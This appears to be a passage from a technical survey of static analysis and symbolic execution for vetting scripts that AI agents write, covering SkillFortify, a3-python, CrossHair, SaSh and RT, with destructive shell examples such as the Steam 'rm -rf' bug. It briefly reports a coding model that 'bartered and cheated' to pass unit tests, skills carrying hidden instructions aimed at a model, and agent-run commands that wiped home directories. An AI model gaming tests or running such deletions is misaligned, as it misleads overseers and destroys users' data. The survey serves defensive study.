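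The benchmark consists of 540 generated skills, half of them malicious, spread evenly over three formats. Each malicious skill contains one of 13 types of attack. SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and flagged none of the 270 benign ones. Twelve of the 20 misses were skills whose only fault was a misleading name, which nobody can detect without a list of legitimate names. Three others contained hidden instructions aimed at the model. SkillFortify did worst on configuration files for tool servers, catching 84 percent of the malicious ones, because these files contain little text to analyse.

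These figures measure how well SkillFortify detects malware. They don't test the theorem that a clean skill stays within its declared capabilities. Most of the detection comes from a catalogue of known dangerous patterns, and Bhardwaj drew both the catalogue and the malicious skills from the same reports of earlier attacks. A rule that combined two signs of data theft fired 44 times and caught nothing that the patterns had missed, which he reports as a negative result. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of how SkillFortify would perform on real skills, because the benign skills were built to contain nothing suspicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real ones often start interpreters and use the network.

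SkillFortify doesn't map the order in which Python statements can run. It extracts commands, URLs, variable names and code blocks from the text and analyzes those. If a script assembles a command from fragments or reads a URL from a file, SkillFortify misses that operation, which is, in Bhardwaj's words, "outside the theorem". Metere's method assumes that unknown code could do anything and raises an alarm, while SkillFortify records no effect and raises no alarm. The refund script contains no URL, shell command or file operation, so SkillFortify would probably conclude that it has no access to anything, unless the rule for calling other skills happened to match.

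### Proving warnings false: a3-python

Much of the work on abstract interpretation has gone into reducing false alarms. Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, gives the example of Astrée, an analyser whose designers aimed for none. According to the overview *Abstract Interpretation*, such tools exist "for specific families of properties and programs". Astrée was designed for flight-control software, which is far more uniform than the scripts an agent writes.

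In *How to train your program verifier* (February 2026), Young and Bjørner of Microsoft describe a3-python, a verifier meant to reduce false alarms on ordinary Python. AI agents wrote it and revised it over thousands of test rounds. It searches for preset kinds of crash, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. For each possible crash, it tries a series of proof methods, starting with those that take the least computation. It first checks whether a test or an exception handler already guards the operation. If that fails, it looks for a barrier certificate. If no proof works, it searches for an input that causes the crash.

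A barrier certificate is a function B of the program's variables that is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every bad state. No step of the program can change B from zero or more to negative. For the refund script with the first guard, B = 1050 − `total` works when the bad states are totals above 2,000. At the start, B is 1,050. A request goes out only if `total` is below 1,000, and it adds at most 50, so B stays positive. In a bad state, B would be below −950. The reasoning is the same as for the fixpoint, but with a formula instead of an interval.

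Young and Bjørner report results for four open-source projects:

| Project | Functions | Possible crashes | Proved impossible | Left over | Confirmed with an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's Adafactor | 8 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| requests | 183 | 183 | 179 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSpeed | 83 | 77 | 74 | 3 | 3 |
| LLM2CLIP | 47 | 55 | 49 | 6 | 5 |

In total, a3-python dismissed 323 of the 336 possible crashes, or 96 percent. Checks that take little compute dismiss many of the warnings. For LLM2CLIP, the tool dismissed 41 of the 55 warnings because the code already contained a guard, and another eight using barrier certificates.

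Knowledge about libraries also matters. Without it, an analyzer must treat every division of one PyTorch array by another as a possible division by zero. After the researchers added facts about how PyTorch code guards against this, a3-python proved PyTorch's own Adafactor, a training algorithm, free of division by zero. LLM2CLIP contains an older copy without the protection, where a3-python found a division that fails when every gradient is zero. The failure raises no error and corrupts the rest of the training run.

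The low rate of false alarms is encouraging, but it comes from the developers' own account of four projects, and they give no rate for missed bugs. A mistake in the verifier would most likely go unnoticed among the 323 dismissed warnings, because nobody reads them. Young and Bjørner saw the coding model "barter and cheat" to pass unit tests, and they say the prototype contains shortcuts. They respond by checking its outputs and testing it aggressively. Confirmed crashes can also need context to interpret. For example, one of the four in requests happens when a function receives a network address without a slash, and analyzing that function alone doesn't show whether any caller supplies one.

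As it stands, a3-python is poorly suited to checking effects, because it wouldn't report a script that deletes the wrong database without crashing. A user could add a line such as `assert total <= 2000`, since a3-python also tries to prove assertions on every path, though Young and Bjørner say that general verification isn't its main purpose. They list no unsupported parts of Python. When a3-python can't follow a call, it either relies on stated facts about the library or runs the call on real values. Running `billing.refund` this way would pay a customer during the analysis.

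### Who writes the transfer functions

Each of these tools needs a rule for every library function a script might call. If a rule is missing, the tool must assume the function could do anything, or the analysis is no longer sound. Agents have access to thousands of functions and services, so writing the rules by hand is a serious obstacle.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a way to have a language model write transfer functions. The model proposes the code, a checker catches structural and typing errors, and a second model suggests repairs. An SMT solver then verifies that the function over-approximates the real operation for every summary it could receive. A mistake by the model therefore wastes time but can't make the analysis unsound. However, the solver needs an exact definition of the operation, which is available for addition but not for something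 like a company's billing service, where there is usually only documentation.

Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose using a language model to analyse such opaque components. Their framework splits a question about a program into small claims, for example that a certain library function never contacts the network. The model judges each claim from documentation, security notices and other material that an ordinary analyser can't use. The framework stores each judgement as an element of a lattice with finitely many levels, so a judgement can rise only a limited number of times, and it revisits claims as new findings come in. The paper illustrates the framework with a worked example. The lattice keeps the judgements orderly and shows which evidence supports which conclusion, but no solver checks the judgements. If the model wrongly judges that a billing call never retries,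 every bound that depends on that claim is also wrong.

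## Searching for a harmful run with symbolic and concolic execution

The interval analysis showed that every refund request is for at most 50 dollars but found no lower limit. It didn't produce an invoice with a negative amount or show what the script would do with one. Symbolic execution searches for such an invoice and for the replies from the billing service that would lead to the harm.

### Formulas in place of values

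King's *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976) described running a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary values. The run proceeds as usual, except that a variable may hold a formula over those symbols. If a program receives x and computes `y = x * 2`, y holds the formula 2x. The **symbolic store** records which formula each variable holds.

Conditional statements are harder, because `if y == 12` can go either way when y is 2x. The engine (the program doing the analysis) forks into two copies. One takes the true branch and adds 2x = 12 to its path condition, while the other takes the false branch and adds 2x ≠ 12. An earlier abstract by King (1975) describes the result as a case analysis, with separate output formulas for each class of inputs.

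At each fork, the engine uses an SMT solver to check whether the path condition has a solution. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) uses this example, and the solver returns x = 6. Anyone can then run the program on 6 to confirm that it takes that branch. If the path condition has no solution, no run can take the path and the engine drops it.

King built a system called EFFIGY for a small PL/I-style language, but he found the theorem provers of his day too weak even for modest languages. Symbolic execution became practical when solvers improved, and Gurfinkel dates its boom to the 2000s in *Symbolic Execution* (2020). KLEE, an engine for C programs that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler published in 2008, is probably the best-known result. It generated tests for the GNU core utilities, such as `ls` and `cp`, and found crashes that had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years.

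According to Bailey and Nicholas, solving the constraints is still the main bottleneck. Floating-point numbers and non-linear arithmetic, such as multiplying two unknowns, remain difficult. Much of the work they review is about keeping the search manageable, for example by analysing only part of a program or steering towards the code most likely to contain a bug.

### One invoice by hand

Suppose the refund script has reached line 9 with an invoice whose contents are unknown. The symbolic store is:

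```
inv["id"] = i      inv["amount"] = a      inv["email"] = e
LIMIT = 50         refunded = []
```

The billing service's replies also come from outside the script, so they are unknowns too. Let r1 and r2 be the replies to the first and second requests, each either "ok" or "timeout". (If the service could also refuse a request, there would be two more paths, and both would end in an uncaught error.) The path condition grows at each branch:

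```
line 9     is a <= 50?
             no    a > 50                                   skip the invoice
             yes   a <= 50
line 12    first request, for a dollars
             ok        a <= 50, r1 = ok                     refunded = [(e, a)]
             timeout   a <= 50, r1 = timeout
line 12    second request, for a dollars
             ok        a <= 50, r1 = timeout, r2 = ok       refunded = [(e, a)]
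             timeout   a <= 50, r1 = timeout, r2 = timeout  refunded = []
```

Line 10 does not fork the execution, because `range(2)` contains no unknown. On both paths through the second request, the script sends the identifier i twice, which breaks the rule against double refunds.

To check another rule, the engine adds the harm to the path condition and queries the solver again. Suppose the rule is that every refund request must be for more than 0 dollars. Just before the first request, the path condition is a <= 50, and the harm is a <= 0:

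```
a <= 50  and  a <= 0        satisfiable, for example a = -1
```

Any number up to 0 satisfies both constraints, so the solver may return 0, which is a harmless refund. A reviewer who cares only about negative amounts should add the constraint a < 0.

One pass through the loop is enough to check this rule because the test on line 9 reads only the current invoice and `LIMIT`, which the script never changes. The same formulas therefore apply to every invoice.

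The solver can't determine whether the billing service ever lists such an invoice. It also can't determine whether the service would refuse a refund of minus 1 dollar or charge the customer a dollar. But the reviewer can use the counterexample to ask someone who knows the service a specific question.

With the corrected test, `0 < inv["amount"] <= LIMIT`, the path condition before the request is a > 0 and a <= 50. If we add a <= 0, no number satisfies all three constraints, which proves that the script never requests a refund of zero or less.

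### Following real runs

**Concolic execution** (from "concrete" and "symbolic") starts from a run on real values. Two tools from 2005 established the approach: DART, by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, and CUTE, by Sen, Marinov and Agha. The tool repeats four steps:

1. Run the program on real values and record the condition at each branch.
2. Choose one recorded condition, negate it and keep the conditions before it.
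3. Ask the solver for values that satisfy the new list.
4. Run the program on those values.

Suppose the first run of the refund script handles an invoice of 80 dollars. It records a > 50 and skips the invoice. Negating that condition gives a <= 50, and the solver returns, say, 20. The second run requests a refund of 20 dollars, receives a confirmation and records a <= 50, r1 = ok. Negating r1 = ok leads to a third run, in which the first request times out and the second succeeds. Negating r2 = ok leads to a fourth, in which both time out, and these four runs cover all four paths. The tool must control the billing service's replies, so the service has to be simulated, which also keeps these runs from paying real customers.

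SAGE, a later tool from Microsoft, negates each condition from a run in turn, so one run can produce many new inputs. This suits large programs, where each run takes a long time.

Concolic execution has an advantage when the solver has no formula for a call. Suppose the script refunds an invoice only if `inv["code"] == checksum(inv["id"])`, and `checksum` is compiled C code. A purely symbolic engine can't express the call as a constraint. A concolic tool has already run the function on a real identifier, say `inv_1`, and recorded the result, 7312. It keeps the identifier fixed, treats 7312 as a constant and uses the solver to generate an invoice with the code 7312, which passes the test on the next run.

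The result holds only for `inv_1`, so the search may miss behaviour that depends on other identifiers. The trick also wouldn't work if the code were fixed and the identifier had to change, because the solver would need to find an identifier with a given checksum, and it still has no formula for that.

Bailey and Nicholas mention a second advantage. A real run shows that its own path is possible, so the tool needs fewer solver queries.

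### CrossHair and Python

Symbolic execution tools for Python are scarce. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, found no well-recognised one, which they attribute to the language's flexibility, including its dynamic typing. One available tool is CrossHair, which is under active development and which Granberry and colleagues used to check model-written contracts.

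CrossHair's *How Does It Work?* explains that CrossHair calls a function repeatedly with proxy objects instead of real arguments. A proxy for a whole number looks like an ordinary `int` to the function, but it holds an expression for the solver Z3. Adding 1 to a proxy for x produces a proxy for x + 1, and comparing a proxy with 0 produces a proxy for a truth value.

At an `if`, Python needs a real True or False, so it calls the `__bool__` method of the truth-value proxy, which queries Z3. If only one answer is possible, the method returns it. If both are, it picks one at random, adds that choice to the path condition and records it so that a later call can take the other branch. CrossHair restarts the function for each path, so it doesn't need to copy a run in progress. Granberry and colleagues call the tool concolic, but its documentation distinguishes it from concolic tools because its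 values start as unknowns and become concrete only when something needs a real value.

CrossHair can't usefully check the refund script as the agent wrote it. It analyses only functions that have a contract, and the script defines no functions. Pointing CrossHair at the file would also be risky, because the tool imports the files it checks, and importing a Python file runs its top-level statements. CrossHair's *The Details* warns users never to target code with side effects, since the tool's protection against disk and network access is imperfect. So someone first has to rewrite lines 9 to 16 as a function that only lists the requests it would send:

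```
def requests_sent(amount: int, answered: tuple[bool, bool]) -> list[int]:
    """post: all(x > 0 for x in __return__)"""
    sent = []
    if amount <= 50:
        for attempt in range(2):
            sent.append(amount)        # in place of billing.refund
            if answered[attempt]:
                break
    return sent
```

The parameter `answered` holds the billing service's behaviour, with False for a timeout. The line that begins with `post:` is the contract, and it acts as the oracle, which means it decides which runs count as harmful. CrossHair also counts an uncaught exception as a failure unless the contract allows it. For this function it should report something like:

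```
false when calling requests_sent(-1, (True, False)) (which returns [-1])
```

CrossHair uses type annotations to decide which proxies to build, and agents' scripts often have none. According to a CrossHair page last edited in 2022, when the tool needs a real value for an argument of unknown type, it tries only integers and strings, and it does not report full coverage. A reviewer would have to add annotations declaring that an invoice has an integer amount and a string identifier.

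Amounts of money are particularly difficult to handle because real scripts may store them as floating-point or decimal numbers. According to the 2022 page, CrossHair can never confirm a contract over a floating-point unknown, because it approximates such values as real numbers. CrossHair's *Changelog* now describes floats modelled on the IEEE standard that computers use, so this limit may no longer apply in full. The changelog also lists a bug, fixed in version 0.0.108, that reduced every unknown of Python's `Decimal` type to zero. Before the fix, CrossHair could not have found a `Decimal` refund of 60 dollars.

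When the solver can't handle an operation, CrossHair substitutes a real value and continues. Granberry and colleagues list string and regular-expression manipulation, date parsing, hashing and C extensions as operations of this kind. The developers are shortening the list. For example, recent versions can often solve for a date that breaks a contract, and they search byte strings without first fixing their contents.

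### Counterexample, exhausted search or spent budget

A search can find a counterexample, run out of paths, or run out of time. Granberry and colleagues gave CrossHair 30 seconds for each condition in 5,406 functions from large web applications. The functions depend on databases, for which an agent had written stand-ins. The results were:

| Outcome | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Found a counterexample or crash | 39.1% |
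| Explored every path, found nothing | 3.6% |
| Stopped after 25 or more paths, found nothing | 28.6% |
| Stopped after 1 to 24 paths, found nothing | 10.0% |
| Could not complete a path | 18.7% |

A counterexample means that the script, as modelled, can break the rule, but it is often a false alarm. In an audit, a language model attributed only 241 of the 2,113 functions in the first row to real bugs. It classed 1,281 as false positives, from causes such as database rows that could not exist and inputs that the application would already have rejected, and 562 as artefacts of the tool. Some of the real bugs came from inputs that a reader could easily overlook. In Apache Superset, for example, a check with `isdigit()` accepted the superscript ², which `int()` then rejected.

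For a short script with few unknowns, checking a counterexample may take only a minute. If the billing service can list a negative amount, the reviewer should reject the script without searching further. If it can't, the reviewer can add that fact as a precondition and search again, because CrossHair stops at the first counterexample and may not have reached a worse one.

If the search covers every path, it supports the much stronger conclusion that the rule holds for every input the contract allows. CrossHair then prints "Confirmed over all paths" if asked to report all results. Its developers say users may treat this as verification, apart from a list of exceptions, whereas Granberry and colleagues call it strong evidence but not a proof. With the test corrected to `0 < amount <= 50`, the function above has few paths, so the search should finish quickly.

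Two of the exceptions affect the refund script. CrossHair assumes that code terminates, but the loop on line 4 never ends if the billing service keeps returning invoices. CrossHair also triggers only exceptions that depend on a function's arguments. *Handling Nondeterminism in CrossHair* (CrossHair and Such, 2022) introduced an option to skip a function and let it return any value. If a reviewer used it for `billing.refund`, the skipped call would always return a value and never time out. The search could then confirm that no invoice receives two requests without ever running the retry. The parameter `answered` avoids this by making the timeout an input.

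The confirmation also relies on CrossHair having no bugs. Version 0.0.111 fixed an error in handling one kind of array that had led CrossHair to confirm contracts with counterexamples.

If the budget runs out, the reviewer knows only that the paths CrossHair tried were safe. Because the total number of paths is unknown, nine safe paths could be nine out of ten or nine out of a million. More time may help, but if the number of paths grows without limit, the search will never finish.

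An unfinished search is easy to mistake for a pass. By default, CrossHair stops after five consecutive attempts without significant progress, and its exit code is 0 whenever it has found no counterexample, whether or not it finished. A system that ran every script for which CrossHair returned 0 would therefore run scripts that CrossHair had barely examined. If no attempt gets past the precondition, the search ends without testing the rule at all, and CrossHair reports separately that it was unable to meet the precondition.

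### The same loop under both methods

The table below compares symbolic execution with the interval analysis of the refund loop. As before, `total` is the sum of all requested refunds, and amounts may be negative. The two guards are also the same. The first stops the script once `total` has reached $1,000, and the second stops it if the next request would take `total` above $1,000.

| Question | Interval analysis | Symbolic execution |
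|---|---|---|
| Can a request be for 0 dollars or less? | Possibly | Yes, for example -1 |
| The same, with the corrected test | No | No |
| Can `total` pass 2,000 dollars? | Possibly | Yes, with an example, if the search gets far enough |
| The same, with the first guard | No | Nothing found, search unfinished |
| The same, with the second guard | Possibly (a false alarm) | Nothing found, search unfinished |

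Without a guard, the smallest harmful run has 21 invoices. If the first request for each 50-dollar invoice times out, the script requests 100 dollars per invoice, or 2,100 dollars in total. A search that stops after ten invoices would miss this run, but the interval analysis raises its warning after a few passes.

With the first guard, the interval analysis finished in a few steps, but symbolic execution has to examine the case of one invoice, then two, then three, and never finishes.

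Symbolic execution is more precise than interval analysis with the second guard. After two requests, the store holds `total` = a1 + a2, and the path condition includes a1 + a2 <= 1000, so the solver can rule out a total above 2,000 on that path. An unfinished search that finds no harmful run is some reason to suspect that the interval analysis's warning is false, but not enough to justify ignoring the warning.

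A reviewer can settle the question by starting the search in the middle of the loop, with `total` as an unknown t that is at most 1,000. The guard lets the script continue only if t + a <= 1000, and t + a is the new total, so the total is still at most 1,000 after the step. The script starts at 0, so the limit holds after any number of requests. The solver can check the step immediately, but someone has to supply the limit of 1,000 first.

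## Checking shell scripts

The refund script calls its tools from Python, but coding agents do much of their work through the shell, the program that reads commands and starts other programs. A shell script is a file of such commands. Metere's analysis of Python does not cover any part of a run carried out by an unanalysed program, and such programs carry out nearly all of a shell script.

### Why shell scripts are hard to analyse

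According to a tutorial at POPL (2026), a programming languages conference, the shell stands apart because it alternates between expanding text and running the result, combines black-box commands, and is highly dynamic.

Expansion happens before each command runs. The shell replaces variables with their values and anything inside `$( )` with the output of the command there. It then splits the results at spaces, unless the script has put them in quotes, and after that it replaces wildcards such as `*` with matching file names. The splitting can surprise people:

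```
X="my path/"
rm $X
```

If `X` is `my path/`, then in `rm $X` the file-deleting command `rm` receives two names, `my` and `path/`. With `"$X"` it would receive one. In Python, a string with a space remains a single argument. Expansion can also supply the command itself, so a reader can't tell from the line `$tool $args` which program will run.

Shell scripts rely on separate programs to copy, delete and download files. These programs are written in many languages and often come without source code. Even a perfect model of the shell would not include the fact that `rm` deletes files.

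Almost any of these programs can fail, and by default the shell ignores the failure and runs the next line with whatever the failed command left behind, whereas an uncaught error stops the refund script. Commands can also fail partially. For example, `rm a b c` may delete any subset of the three files, so that one line has eight possible outcomes.

### The Steam updater bug

In 2015, the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store, deleted everything that some users had the right to change. (It is the script whose two attempted repairs ShellCheck misjudged.) The fault lies in two of its 450 lines:

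```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` is the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. For `/opt/steam/update.sh`, this gives `/opt/steam`. The `cd` command enters that folder. If it succeeds, the `&&` lets `echo` print the current folder's path, which the script stores in `STEAMROOT`. The last line deletes everything in that folder to make room for the new version.

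Now suppose the user starts the script from inside its own folder, as plain `update.sh`. The name has no slash to remove, so the shell tries to enter a folder called `update.sh`. That is a file, so `cd` fails, `echo` never runs and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything from the root of the file system down.

ShellCheck had no rule for this in 2015. It now warns about an `rm` command in which a slash follows a variable, and it recommends writing `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which stops the script if the variable is empty and would have prevented the disaster. But because the rule matches text, it misses the same bug if the slash moves from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment. It also still warns if the script first checks that `STEAMROOT` isn't empty, which makes the deletion safe.

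Checking commands one at a time doesn't help here either, because whether the `rm` line is harmless or destructive depends on a value that the script set 342 lines earlier. *CARE* (2026) describes a guard of this kind, which allows, warns about or denies each shell command on its own just before it runs.

### SaSh's search for the bug

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, introduces SaSh, which applies symbolic execution to whole shell scripts. On the Steam updater, SaSh treats `${0%/*}` as an unknown string and forks at the `&&` into one path where `cd` succeeds and one where it fails. The failed path prints nothing, so SaSh adds `STEAMROOT = ""` to its path condition. At `rm`, SaSh finds that the command on this path deletes `/*` and checks this against a rule that no command may delete a critical path. It reports the line number and the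 cause, an empty `$STEAMROOT`. It gives no such warning for the version that tests the variable first.

SaSh adds the safety rule to the path condition and generally warns only if no values satisfy both, which means that harm is certain on that path. In the search for negative refunds, by contrast, a single odd invoice was enough for a warning. A script that runs `rm -rf "$1"`, where `$1` is whatever the user typed, gets no warning from SaSh because most values of `$1` are harmless. Lazarek and colleagues chose this approach because almost every `rm` is dangerous under some malicious input, and a tool that reported them all would be useless.

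### Commands and files as formulas

SaSh knows what a command does from a specification with three parts. For `rm -r x` it amounts to this:

```
usage assertion   x is a folder, or a file that the script has read
on success        x is deleted
on failure        nothing changes
```

As a rough test for data loss, SaSh checks whether a script overwrites a file before anything has read it. It therefore reports `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, where the second move overwrites `x.txt` before it is read. A command can need different specifications for different options. For example, `rm` without `-r` accepts only files. Experts wrote the specifications by hand for a small set of commands.

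The specifications act on a model of the file system, which is a flat list of paths. Each path is a file, a folder or deleted, and the model also records whether the script has read it. A flat list is easy for a solver to handle, but it doesn't record that one path lies inside another. The 2025 position paper by Lazarek and colleagues used the following script as an example of a bug that a good analysis should find:

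```
rm -r "$1"
cat "$1/config"
```

If a script deletes the folder `$1` and then runs a command that needs `$1/config`, the second command always fails. SaSh's current model probably can't detect this, because it stores paths in a flat list, where deleting `$1` doesn't change the entry for `$1/config`. The model also leaves out permissions and file contents.

### How many words a variable becomes

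In 2007, *ABASH*, by Mazurak and Zdancewic, used abstract interpretation to study word splitting in scripts for bash, a common shell. It tracked whether each value could become no words, one word, or more than one. ABASH warned when a name built from several parts, such as `$IMAGE/$1/var/tmp`, could split, because the programmer almost certainly meant a single path.

Using ABASH, Mazurak and Zdancewic found real bugs in 20 of 49 scripts from public repositories, and 11 of the 49 produced false alarms. They also had ABASH warn whenever an argument might contain a hidden option, such as `-e`, which makes the Perl interpreter run code. Hidden options are a real problem, but this warning appeared for 39 of the 49 scripts and most instances were not exploitable, so there were too many warnings to be useful.

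SaSh keeps ABASH's count of words and adds the known beginning and end of the string. Consider `rm -rf $1/usr`, which resembles a line in a 2001 iTunes updater that wiped users' drives. SaSh's summary of the argument is:

```
prefix   none
suffix   "/usr"
fields   1 or more
```

A field is a word that results from splitting. If `$1` is `/Volumes/Old ` with a space at the end, the shell passes `/Volumes/Old` and `/usr` to `rm` as separate targets, and the second is a system folder. The summary is enough to predict this. Quoting the argument would produce exactly one field, so `/usr` would not be a separate target.

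SaSh discards everything between the prefix and the suffix. It also treats the output of a command inside `$( )` as an arbitrary string, unless the specifications define what that command prints.

### Assuming that commands succeed

If SaSh considered every possible failure, the number of paths would double with each command. Instead it assumes that commands succeed, and explores failure only where the script itself branches on it, for example with `if`, `&&` or `||`. The Steam bug is within reach because of the `&&` in the assignment. Suppose an agent writes a simpler clean-up:

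```
cd "$build"
rm -rf *
```

If `cd` fails, `rm` deletes the contents of the folder the script was already in. Neither line contains a branch, so by SaSh's rule the analysis considers only the case where `cd` succeeds. Joining the two lines with `&&` prevents this deletion, and an agent's instructions could tell it to do this.

SaSh also assumes that a command either succeeds or fails completely. Suppose the refund script were in shell and handled the retry like this, with `billing` as a command-line tool:

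```
billing refund "$id" "$amount" || billing refund "$id" "$amount"
```

The `||` runs the second command only if the first one fails, so SaSh would explore both cases. But if the specification for `billing refund` were modeled on the one for `rm`, a failed refund would change nothing in the model, and the path with the retry would contain only one refund. To catch the double refund, the specification would have to include the possibility that a failed refund still moved money.

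### What SaSh found

The main test of SaSh used 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, from sources such as Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Debian bug tracker. Six of the scripts, each one to four lines long, come from reports about commands that Claude ran. Two of these wiped a home directory, and in another a failed `cd` preceded `rm -rf *`. SaSh found all the documented bugs in those six scripts.

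| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Scripts with a bug found, of 61 | 60 | 19 |
| Bugs found in reworded scripts, of 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Fixed bugs that still produced a warning | 0 | 7 |

Lazarek and colleagues generously counted any ShellCheck warning related to the bug as a success. Eighteen of its 42 successes come from a single database backup script that used the wrong comment symbol. ShellCheck scored zero on the reworded scripts, which behave the same as the originals but contain different text. A low score was likely because the researchers wrote these from scripts on which ShellCheck had succeeded, but the zero does show how much ShellCheck depends on exact wording.

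SaSh missed one bug, in a Debian installation script. When run with an option that should only print a list of packages, the script also deletes the folder the user named. Scripts are often meant to delete a folder the user names, and SaSh can't detect that this user only wanted a list.

The result of 115 out of 116 needs some caution, because the researchers derived SaSh's list of bugs from a review of the same benchmark. The list has eight classes:

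| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting a critical path | `rm -rf "$HOME"` |
| Dangerous word splitting | `rm -rf /usr/$1` |
| Data loss | `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt` |
| A command that must fail | `rm a.txt; cat a.txt` |
| Mismatched input or output | `VAR=$(mv a b)`, though `mv` prints nothing |
| Missing command | `command -v foo \|\| foo abc`, which runs `foo` only if it isn't installed |
| Misused name | `cd "$UNBOUND"`, with a variable that nothing has set |
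| Faulty control flow | a loop that never ends |

The test therefore measures how well SaSh finds the kinds of bug it was designed to find. Better evidence comes from 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and vLLM, in which SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs. The researchers checked each one by hand, and maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Many of the bugs are ordinary slips, such as a mistyped variable or missing quotes. SaSh looked for eight classes of bug, so these results don't show how many bugs of other kinds it missed.

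The finding that SaSh raised no false alarms is narrow, because the researchers counted a false alarm only when SaSh still warned about a bug after its fix. They also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts, but only to measure its running time, and they don't report how many warnings they rejected while finding the 70 new bugs.

### Types for pipelines

Shell scripts often join commands with the symbol `|`, which passes the output of one command to the next as lines of text. Such a chain is called a pipeline. The position paper on shell analysis contains another attempted repair of the Steam script, which adds a subfolder to the path before deleting. To choose the subfolder, it finds out which Linux distribution is running:

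```
lsb_release -a | grep '^desc' | cut -f 2
```

`lsb_release` prints lines that start with labels such as `Description:`, but `grep '^desc'` keeps only lines that start with lowercase `desc`, so no line ever matches. The pipeline prints nothing, the script never sets the subfolder, and the original danger returns.

*RT*, by Li, Lazarek and colleagues, describes a checker of the same name that finds mistakes like this by giving every command a type. A type consists of two regular expressions (patterns for text), one for the lines the command accepts and one for the lines it prints. RT works through the pipeline from left to right and checks that each command accepts every line the previous one can print. If not, it produces an example of a line that the next command doesn't accept. For the Steam repair, no line fits both the labels of `lsb_release` and the pattern `desc`, so the output type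 of `grep` is empty, and RT warns that the command can never print anything.

RT correctly classified 91 percent of 954 test programs as correct or buggy. A tool that never warned would have scored 77 percent, because 730 of the programs were correct. RT accepted 96 percent of the correct programs and caught 72 percent of the buggy ones, 52 percentage points more than ShellCheck. More than half of the buggy programs were written by a language model that the researchers had prompted to make common mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes agents make when they are trying to be correct.

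RT missed 63 buggy programs. In 49 of them, nobody had specified the expected output format, so RT had nothing to compare the output with. When the researchers added annotations with these formats, RT missed only 14 programs, and its accuracy rose to 97 percent. RT assumes that any command missing from its database can accept and print any text.

### Scripts made of cloud commands

Agents readily use the command-line tools that cloud providers offer for managing servers, storage and databases. In a case study of virtual machines on Microsoft Azure, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that the agent writing shell scripts was the most efficient, averaging 1.6 steps per task. It made more errors on tasks where it first had to look up the current state of the cloud.

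Consider a script of this kind, with an invented tool called `cloud`, that should delete the storage volumes used for staging:

```
cloud volume list | grep staging | cut -d' ' -f1 | xargs -n1 cloud volume delete
```

The tool lists the volumes, `grep` keeps the lines that contain "staging", `cut` extracts the identifier at the start of each line, and `xargs` runs the delete command once for each identifier.

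SaSh has no specification for `cloud`, so it uses an empty one and models the deletion as having no effect. It would report nothing about the deletion, even if the agent had forgotten the `grep` and deleted every volume. Metere's rule of assuming the worst about unknown programs would instead flag every script that calls `cloud`. SaSh can also miss code that arrives during the run, because it follows `eval`, which runs a string as shell code, only when it knows the whole string in advance. ABASH warned about every `eval`.

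SaSh can still find general shell mistakes in such a script, like the use of an unset variable. A simpler check is whether a command is valid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The checker examines the syntax, whether the program exists, and whether the options appear in the program's help text. It caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands but wrongly rejected 10 percent of valid ones because the help text was incomplete. The PocketOS deletion was a valid request, so this kind of check would have let it through.

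To go further, someone has to specify what each cloud command does. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces specifications automatically for ordinary commands. A language model turns a command's documentation into a list of valid options. The system then runs the command in a sandbox with many combinations of options and files, and records the system calls and the changes to files. For `rm` alone it generates 8,749,056 combinations. The specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands.

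This approach works poorly for `cloud volume delete`, whose important effect is on a remote machine. A trace would show the command reading a password file and sending data over the network, but no change to local files. If the test runs could reach the real service, they would delete real volumes. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which cloud tools commonly use to choose the account.

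A person could write the specification by hand and extend SaSh's model with a list of volumes that marks production volumes as critical. But SaSh warns only when harm is certain, and the volume identifier comes from the output of `cloud volume list`, which is unknown before the run. The identifier could belong to a staging volume, so SaSh would not warn. For irreversible deletions, the analysis should approve the script only if it can rule out that the volume is in production.

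RT can answer that question if someone describes the list. Suppose each line contains an identifier, an environment and a name, separated by spaces:

```
assumed output of the list:   vol-[0-9a-f]+ (staging|production) [a-z-]+
required output of grep:      vol-[0-9a-f]+ staging [a-z-]+
```

The script as written fails this check. A possible counterexample is `vol-7f3 production staging-backup`, a production volume with "staging" in its name. `grep staging` would keep that line, and the script would delete the volume. If the agent changes the pattern to `' staging '`, with a space on each side, only the middle field can match and the check passes. This result assumes that names contain no spaces. If the real tool allows them, a production volume called "old staging copy" would still match and be deleted.

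## How path explosion limits the search

**Path explosion** is the exponential growth in the number of paths as a script gains branches, loops and possible failures. It is why a symbolic search of the refund script never finishes, and why SaSh can finish analyzing long shell scripts only by ignoring most of the ways a command can fail. Several remedies exist, but nearly all involve a tradeoff.

### Counting the paths in the refund script

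Suppose the billing service returns one full page of 100 disputed invoices and answers every request. The script either skips or refunds each invoice. Because the engine treats the amounts as unknown, it has to consider every combination, which makes 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a million paths a second, the search would take about 4 × 10^16 years.

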